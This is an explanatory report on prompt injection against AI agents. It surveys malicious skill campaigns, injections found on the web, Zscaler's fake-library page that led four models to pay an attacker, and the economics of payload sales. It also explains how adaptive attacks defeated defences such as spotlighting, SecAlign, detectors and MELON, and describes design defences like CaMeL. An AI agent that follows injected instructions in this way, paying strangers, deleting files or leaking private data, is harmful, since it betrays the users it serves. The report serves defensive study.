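The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, while the number it considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000. By the end of that period, about 0.3% of the skills examined were malicious and about 2.8% were suspicious. The repositories may have grown as well, so the share of skills that were malicious didn't necessarily rise fivefold. Some malicious skills override the user's instructions or subtly change the agent's behaviour, while others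 steal data or install ordinary malware. Many of the suspicious ones are just tools that a criminal could easily adapt.

The share was far higher on ClawHub in February. Bitsight's *Best Platforms for Securing Against AI Agents and Agentic AI in 2026* describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed 341 malicious skills there, about 12% of the registry. By these figures, ClawHub had only about 2,800 skills at the time, so a single campaign could make up a large part of it. The number of malicious skills more than doubled within 15 days. The ClawHavoc skills installed programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

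Attackers also imitate trusted software. Help Net Security describes a campaign called FakeGit that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers to get into public registries where people look for tools.

In these campaigns, the attacker makes money from what the skill steals and doesn't need to convince a buyer that it works. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that people around Moltbook lost money as wallet-draining skills and cryptocurrency scams spread, and that one such skill reached the site's front page. It gives no total and doesn't separate losses to hijacked agents from losses to ordinary scams.

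### Companies that pay for attacks

AI companies also buy injections to train and test their models. In their *IH-Challenge* tests, OpenAI's researchers usually offered bounties of $510 each, more than the price of three months of the cheapest subscription Proofpoint found. They paid people who found a working attack, and they could check each attempt on the system they cared about.

A criminal buyer pays in advance and can rarely test the text on the victim's system. A skilled attacker may therefore do better selling to a company than on a forum, at least for attacks on well-known models. But a company normally pays only one bounty for a flaw and then tries to fix it, while a criminal seller can sell the same text many times until it stops working.

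### Injections on the open web

If the criminal tools were in wide use, their output should show up in emails and on web pages. In July, Proofpoint had not yet seen regular or large-scale use of hidden payloads in email. It suspects attackers have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Bitsight's later data show more discussion on forums, but they don't measure attacks.

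Scans of the web give a more direct picture. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection patterns. Most of the matches were false positives from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, an article of this kind, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. SecurityWeek reports that Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove the false positives.

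Many of the remaining injections were harmless. Some were pranks, such as telling an agent to tweet like a bird, and others were meant to make AI summaries remind readers to check the facts. Website owners also used injections to keep AI agents away or to improve their search rankings. The malicious ones were designed to steal data or delete files. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Without the underlying number, this increase could describe a very small problem. Google's scan also left out social media, including sites like Moltbook.

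The security company Forcepoint searched public websites for similar phrases and found attempts at fraud. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with steps for an agent to follow, and another tried to send agents to a donation link. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling. The templates could have come from a commercial generator, or people could have copied them from each other's pages. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

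Unit 42 identified 22 techniques that attackers had used on live pages to build and hide payloads. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 separate injections meant to make AI ad reviewers approve it. Some were in invisible text, some were assembled by code after the page loaded, and some were in other languages. The attacker probably used so many because they did not know which would work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker.

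Before this, most real cases had been minor, such as notes hidden in CVs to get good ratings from automated recruiters and in academic papers to get good reviews. Job applicants can write these notes themselves, so much of the injection on the web needs no seller.

#### Paying for a fake library

The security company Zscaler tested a live attack on a range of models. According to SC Media, the attack used a website that offered a fake Python library and was full of keywords to rank highly in searches. Hidden text contained instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars, and the code to do it. Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept their demands between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

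Zscaler gave an agent a web browser and a cryptocurrency payment tool in an isolated environment, told it to help developers with coding problems, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested on the page, so it shows no sign that the page ever earned anything. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories for similar sites, which requested small payments under other pretexts, such as settling a copyright dispute.

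### What a payload is worth

A payload is awkward to sell. The first buyer can copy it for free and pass it on or resell it. The seller also can't let buyers read it before they pay, because anyone who has read it no longer needs to buy it.

Buyers also have trouble judging a payload's quality. They can test it on their own account with a popular assistant, but the victim's agent may have a different model, system prompt, filter and set of tools. A video of a successful attack is poor evidence, since the seller picked the target and could have repeated the attempt until it worked.

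The trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus programs, has similar difficulties and has partly solved them. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that sellers on HackForums rely on free trials, reputation and vouching by earlier customers. On exploit.in, the community also arbitrates disputes in public. A buyer can check a disguised file against antivirus programs before using it, but there is no good equivalent test for payloads. A free trial of a payload would also give away the product itself, rather than a single disguised file as with a crypter.

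A single manual crypter job can cost a few dollars, while one seller asked $8,000 to $12,000 a month for an exclusive version. Exclusivity is valuable because antivirus companies learn to recognise disguises that many criminals share. Exclusive payloads should be valuable for the same reason, since companies use attacks they have already seen to improve filters and safety training. A seller with many subscribers earns more, but the product becomes less effective sooner.

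Model updates shorten a payload's life further. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that a given jailbreak stops working as companies update their models and filters, although the underlying weakness remains. This favours subscriptions over single texts, because subscribers can expect new versions. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes a similar shift among people who use jailbreaks, from copying prompts to following repeatable routines in which they test a prompt, disguise it and try again on other models.

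A payload that works on many models is worth more, because an attacker rarely knows which model will read it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's best emails often worked unchanged on other companies' models, while Zscaler's fake library fooled 4 of 26 models. The agent's permissions matter even more. Forcepoint points out that an agent that can send emails or make payments is a much more valuable target than one that can only summarise pages.

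#### When a subscription pays for itself

Suppose a criminal subscribes to a generator for *F* dollars a month and uses it to build a page like the one Zscaler found. Each month *n* agents read the page, and a share *w* of them can make payments. Of those, a share *s*₁ obey the generated payload, and a share *s*₀ would have obeyed a free one copied from the web. Each payment is worth *v* dollars. Ignoring the cost of running the site, the subscription is worth buying if

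*n* × *w* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *v* > *F*

Proofpoint's lowest price gives *F* = 150, and $3 is the middle of the range that Zscaler reported. The other values are assumptions: one agent in a hundred can pay, free payloads never work, and the generated payload works on 4 of 26 equally common models. The criminal then needs 50 payments a month, so 32,500 agents have to read the page. The table changes one assumption at a time.

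| Assumption | Agents that must read the page each month |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 32,500 |
| One agent in ten can pay | 3,250 |
| An update leaves only one of the 26 models vulnerable | 130,000 |
| A free payload already works on three of the four vulnerable models | 130,000 |
| Each hijacked agent pays $300 | 325 |

A fake library page is unlikely to attract 32,500 agents a month, so the subscription looks like a bad purchase under the starting values. It would look worthwhile with the $300 payment in the last row, but a payment that large is far more likely to need a person's approval. Owners who set low spending limits make this kind of attack less profitable even if their agents' models are easy to fool.

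Stealing data by email needs far fewer victims. Suppose 5% of recipients have an agent that reads their mail and can send files without asking, 1% of those agents obey, and a stolen file is worth $500. These figures are also assumptions. Each email then earns 25 cents on average, and 600 emails a month cover the subscription.

The criminal could also deceive the recipients themselves. If one person in a thousand falls for an ordinary phishing email and loses $500, each email earns an average of 50 cents, twice as much as the injection. This fits Proofpoint's explanation for why attackers have been slow to switch. But attackers can do both, because white text fits into an email that also tries to fool a human reader. The combined email would earn 75 cents, unless the hidden text triggers spam filters. If filters stopped a third of the emails that would otherwise have arrived, the average would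 fall back to 50 cents, and the criminal would have gained nothing by paying for the generator.

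## Training and filters as defences, and how they are tested

Spam filters protect agents from injections only by accident, but developers have also built defences specifically against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most had let almost no attacks through in their developers' tests, but failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them.

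### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, which researchers at Microsoft proposed in 2024, alters untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The software may put markers around the text, insert a symbol between its words, or encode it. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. With a symbol between words, the hotel agent's reply would reach Maria's assistant as "late^check-in^is^confirmed". A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the real task last.

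Both methods are easy to apply and work with any model, but they depend on the model correctly judging which instructions to follow. One successful attack on prompt sandwiching used a fake access rule, which presented the attacker's steps as the way to get a validation that the user's request needed first. Repeating the request doesn't help against this, because the agent takes those steps to fulfil the request. Marking the text doesn't show the agent whether such a rule is real, since a hotel's real conditions for a late check-in would have the same mark.

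Nasr and colleagues tried both methods on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

### Training on injected examples

Other developers train the model itself. StruQ trains a model on requests whose data contains an injected instruction, with the correct response as the target. SecAlign adds the wrong response, so that the model learns from the contrast. For an input *x*, let *y*⁺ be a response that does what the user asked and *y*⁻ one that follows the injection. If *x* is Maria's question with the hotel agent's reply, *y*⁺ tells her that late check-in is fine and *y*⁻ emails her passport number. Training then reduces this loss:

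*L* = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss *L* is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the good response and cuts the probability of the bad one to a tenth of its starting value. The bracket is then log 20, and with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.05.

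The formula doesn't include where an instruction came from, so a model can reduce the loss by learning what the injections in its training set look like, and it may then miss one that looks different. Meta's version of SecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive one. StruQ failed in every case they tried. Most of the successful attacks on these trained models imitated system-level instructions. SecAlign had also done badly with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails.

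Image recognition researchers had the same problem a decade earlier. Training a model on a fixed set of doctored images gave it little protection against new ones. Training helped when developers generated new attacks against the current version of the model at every training step, but only against the kinds of attack they generated.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. A developer can add one without changing the main model.

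False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose a travel company's assistants receive a million messages a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages would catch 90 attacks and block 9,999 honest messages. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would still block about 1,000. For this reason, PromptShield, a detector and benchmark from 2025, focuses on performance at very low false-alarm rates.

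Detectors also usually lack the context to spot a lie. One attack that got past Protect AI's detector was worded as a company policy on logging calendar changes, and an agent that complied with it deleted a file. If the detector flagged all such sentences, it would block a lot of ordinary office email.

DataSentinel looks for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. It tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so DataSentinel flags the text. The developers trained the checking model against attacks designed to evade it, but Nasr and colleagues still evaded it every time. In one test, the main model was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to sort spam instead. The successful text presented sentiment as a clue for spotting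 spam, which redefined the task without openly cancelling it.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If Maria's assistant tries to email her passport number when asked only to summarise the hotel's reply, the reply must have caused the attempt. An attacker who knows about the second run can add a sentence telling the agent to ignore the injected instructions if it is only summarising. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% without it. The second rate was that high because the automated search happened to find texts that took effect only in the first run.

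### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

All of Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to propose better texts. The attacks differ in how they make the next proposals:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text should help. It needs full access to the model, and the researchers found it unreliable on language models.
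- A reinforcement learning attack trains a second language model to write the texts, with a reward for those that come closer to working.
- A search attack keeps a population of texts and has a language model vary the most successful ones, much as a breeder would.

The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence and checked the successes by hand. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

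| Defence | How it works | Tested against | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 100% |
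| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Injection | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Dummy task with a secret word | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a harmless task | Injection | 95% |

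The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark. They also gave a selected set of scenarios to both human contestants and the search attack. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 69 against MELON, but these counts depend partly on how many people tried.

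The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to Maria's assistant would lack. For example, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers put no tight limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how hard that would be. Their results refute the claim that these defences are robust, but the defences can still be useful. The researchers recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

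#### Why a fixed list overstates safety

A test with a fixed list measures an average. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that attack *a* succeeds, the result for a list of *n* attacks is

(1/*n*) × [ *p*(*a*₁) + … + *p*(*a*ₙ) ]

An attacker who can experiment cares about the largest *p*(*a*) among all possible texts. If a defence always stops 99 of 100 listed attacks and always fails against the last, the attacks' average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that last text succeeds every time. The most effective text may not even be on the list.

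Developers widen the gap when they design or train a defence using known attacks and then test it on similar ones. The attacks on a list are often old, and may have been written for models that nobody uses any more. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates. They describe the result as a "false sense of security".

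### Training against automated attackers

The leading laboratories have responded by automating attacks and using them in training. Google DeepMind (2025) described a system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways to find weaknesses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one of these attacks, in which the attacker can read only the model's text and not its internal probabilities. This is closer to an outsider's position.

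OpenAI's attacker is a model called GPT-Red. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI trained it through self-play and rewarded it for the attacks it found. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. The same approach had worked for image recognition, but now a language model writes the attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red's tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On attacks that people had written for a public contest, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The two measures differ, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but the smaller improvement on the contest attacks is consistent with the training helping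 most against attacks that resemble GPT-Red's own. The contest result is the better guide to how the model would cope with unfamiliar attackers.

### Public contests

The contest attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. It ran its first large contest for agents with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. That figure combines different kinds of attack. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the user is the attacker and talks a medical assistant into revealing another patient's records.

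A later contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent uses tools, writes code or operates a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email, tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it achieved its goal and the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of what had happened.

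The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

These percentages depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit the attack for a verdict only if it looked promising. They submitted about 68,000 attacks, and 8,648 passed. That is 12.8% of submitted attacks but 3.2% of all attempts.

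The contest was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only one message to persuade the agent, and an agent that did the harm but told the user usually counted as a success for the defence.

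*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for indirect injections against production agents. The contest would test the model together with the software that runs it, as a real attacker would encounter them.

### The latest figures

Laboratories now benchmark new models against attacks from these contests. The table gives the most recent exact figures and the conditions of each test.

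| Test | Model | Attempts | Safeguards around the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Apparently none | 0.2% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Apparently none | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | None | 3.70% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | Injection probes and a check on risky actions | 0% |
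| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red test, indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |
| Same | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 | Not stated | 2.5% |

The Opus 5 figures are Anthropic's, as reported in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Gemini 4 figures are from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which covers a set of tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The article puts Anthropic's models "close behind" the two Gemini models but gives no exact injection rates for them. Those models presumably include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which the article names in its results for another test.

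This table can't be used to rank the companies. Two of the tests share the name of Gray Swan's benchmark but use different attacks, which affects the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The tests in earlier documents differed even more. According to VentureBeat's comparison from mid-2026, Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test that it has since dropped because recent models nearly always pass it.

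Comparisons within one test are safer. On Gray Swan's tracker, the most vulnerable model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that attackers compromised 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Low rates for the best commercial models therefore do not protect someone whose agent runs on a weak open one. A company's next model may also be weaker in some respects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI admitting that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks during development, which led the company to adjust when they refuse.

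It is encouraging that none of the 129 scenarios in the browser test proved vulnerable, but the true rate could still be as high as roughly 2%, even for the kinds of attack tested. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

Gray Swan's benchmark is itself a fixed list. For the first version, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model in the contest. Running them on a newer model shows whether old attacks still work, but nobody revises the ones that fail. The attacks are better than those on most lists because skilled people wrote them recently and for money. However, Gray Swan gives each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models to help improve its defences, so a laboratory may have seen part of the benchmark before its new model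 is tested. The table's success rates within 15 attempts are for attacks drawn from such a list, and an attacker who adapted to the new model would probably do better.

### When the attack comes from another agent

In the contest scenarios, the attacker controls an outside source such as an email, a web page or a code file. None of the published examples uses a subagent's report or another agent's message. A model may do well on all of these tests and still trust other agents too much, as the models in Lupinacci and colleagues' 2025 experiment did.

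One test in the GPT-6 Astra system card comes close to testing prompt injection between agents. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and it can reach a simulated message board for agents. Messages on the board encourage the agent to disclose private information, promise favours or approve access that it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

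Astra's result of zero is the best evidence so far that training can make a model resist other agents' instructions. But the test used fixed messages, and no other agent replied or changed its approach. The messages were also easy to distrust because they were on a message board the user never mentioned. Maria's assistant, however, has to deal with a hotel's agent because she asked it to, and a booking subagent has to accept tasks from its orchestrator. OpenAI notes that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, Codex, although it has noticed such communication in internal testing.

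### What repetition adds

A low success rate per attempt protects an agent only if the attacker gets few attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Measured success rates rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5. Against the next model, Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer screen without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. When the same model worked in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. For Opus 5, the single-attempt rate of 0.2% would imply 3.0% within 15 independent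 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

The likely reason, again, is that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose that one scenario in ten is vulnerable, with a 10% chance per attempt, and that the other nine never fail. The average rate for a single attempt is 1%, as before. After 100 attempts, nearly all the vulnerable scenarios have failed and none of the others have, so the overall rate is about 10% instead of 63%. Whenever the chance *p* varies between scenarios and has the average *m*,

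average of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] ≤ 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

so the formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit for an attacker who just keeps drawing from the same pool of attacks. A failed attempt is then a small piece of evidence that the scenario is one of the safe ones.

An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit, because later attempts are better than the first. In Gray Swan's contest, by contrast, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. As a group, the 464 participants neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient, though a few individuals may have.

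The outcomes of attacks on agents that run on the same model are also linked. Suppose an attacker sends one payload to 100 customers of Maria's travel company, and each customer's assistant has a 1% chance of obeying. If the chances were independent, there would usually be zero, one or two victims. If the payload works on either all the assistants or none, there are no victims 99% of the time and 100 victims 1% of the time. The average is one victim in both cases, but in the second the company can learn very little from a long period without victims about how bad the first success will be.

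### Solved or manageable

The companies that report these falling rates don't expect them to reach zero. OpenAI trains against prompt injection but thinks the problem may never be fully solved. Writing about its office software, Google calls indirect injection "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". It expects no single defence to be enough and combines training with monitoring and simpler filters.

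Boris Cherny of Anthropic puts more weight on the progress. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that a well-trained model, injection probes and the checks on actions in Claude Code together bring the attack success rate down to "~0". His claim is compatible with Google's, since a rate can be close to zero without a guarantee that it will stay there. They differ more on how much a low measured rate is worth when the attacker can adapt.

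The argument for layering defences is that their failure rates multiply. If an attack gets past the model 0.2% of the time and past a detector 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, it gets past both 0.02% of the time. But plausible requests tend to get past models and detectors alike. If half of the attacks that got past the model also got past the detector, the combined rate would be 0.1%, five times as high. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones, so the lower figure is safe to use only for attackers who don't adapt.

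Even then, a 0.02% success rate across a million emails would mean 200 hijacked assistants. A travel company could probably accept that if the worst outcome was a misreported check-in time, but not if each hijacked assistant could send a customer's passport number to any address.

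## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A travel company that expects 200 of every million emails to hijack an assistant can still limit what a hijacked assistant can do. If its assistants cannot send passport numbers to unknown addresses, even the most persuasive payload won't get the attacker any. Developers who use such defences put the limits in ordinary software around the model and assume the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

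### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. An agent can leak data even without an email tool. If it can load an image from any web address, it can put a stolen number into the address, and the attacker's server receives the number with the request. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a flaw, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources themselves, as MCP encourages them to.

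Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change anything or communicate externally. The last item is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes files or books the wrong room. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

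Maria's assistant needs all three. It reads messages from hotels, holds her card and passport details, and can send emails and make payments. The company could let it read messages only from vetted hotels, but then Maria couldn't book anywhere else, and without her card and passport details it couldn't make the bookings for her. Meta's example of a travel assistant keeps access to both outside messages and personal details, but restricts the actions. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has put together itself. The confirmation step works only while people read what they approve, and Meta warns that users may confirm blindly.

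Two agents that each follow the rule can still break it together. Suppose the browsing subagent reads strangers' web pages and sends web requests but has no private data. The booking subagent has Maria's card and can pay, but it reads only tasks from the orchestrator. Each agent has two of the three abilities. The false sentence about verifying the card can still get from the web page into the browsing agent's report, and from there into the booking agent's task. Together, the agents have then read untrusted text, used private data and sent it out. The rule holds for the whole system only if the company treats a message as untrusted whenever any of its content came from an untrusted source. By that standard, the booking agent has all three abilities and needs supervision.

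### Designs that separate planning from reading

Splitting an agent into parts helps if something restricts what passes between them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

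| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
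| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and stores its answers in variables that the planner can't read | The values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program that calls tools and models without tools | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The first step, but not the wording of the answer |

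"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the dual LLM design or a program for a booking assistant. A hotel description might tell the assistant to put the customer's personal data in the comments field. The model that reads the description has no tools, so it can't fill in that field. It could still give the hotel an undeserved high rating, which might get the hotel the booking.

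Each design gives up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in it and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the result as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL works as follows:

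1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the results of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value of the requested type, such as a date.
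4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, which allows or denies the call.

For Maria's question about late check-in, the privileged model might write this program:

```
reply = ask_hotel("Is check-in after midnight possible?")
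late = quarantined_model("Is it possible?", reply, type=yes_or_no)
tell_user(late)
```

The hotel agent's reply includes the demand for Maria's passport and card numbers, but only the quarantined model reads it. Even if the reply completely fools that model, the model can return only "yes" or "no". The program has no line that sends an email, and nothing in the reply can add one. The worst the attacker can do is give Maria a wrong answer about check-in, though she also doesn't find out that someone asked for her passport number.

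Now suppose Maria asks the assistant to send the hotel her passport number at whatever address the hotel gives:

```
reply = ask_hotel("Where should the guest send her passport number?")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address", reply, type=email)
send_email(to=address, body=passport_number)
```

This program sends an email, and the attacker can choose the address. With the dual LLM design alone, the passport number would go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter has a record of where the address came from (the hotel agent's reply) and who may receive the passport number (only Maria, the travel company and the hotel's listed addresses). The attacker's address is not among these, so the interpreter stops the email or asks Maria whether to send it. It would do the same if the hotel really had started using a new address, because it can check where a value came from but not whether the value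 is true.

Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, Maria gets so many questions that she starts approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't consider prompt injection solved.

### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. With no attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. The test used the competitors' adaptation of CaMeL, which may not perform as well as the original.

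Unlike other agents, CaMeL's planner also needs the format of a tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that processes the output before any output exists. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add this information to the tool descriptions before CaMeL performed reasonably. Even then, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks in a test of industrial maintenance work by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

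They ran CaMeL without any policies on tool calls, which leaves out step 5. Without those checks, the attacker in the second program for Maria would get her passport number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed, so a score from a run without policies overstates how useful the fully protected agent is.

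CaMeL is also slower and more expensive. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

### Labels without a fixed program

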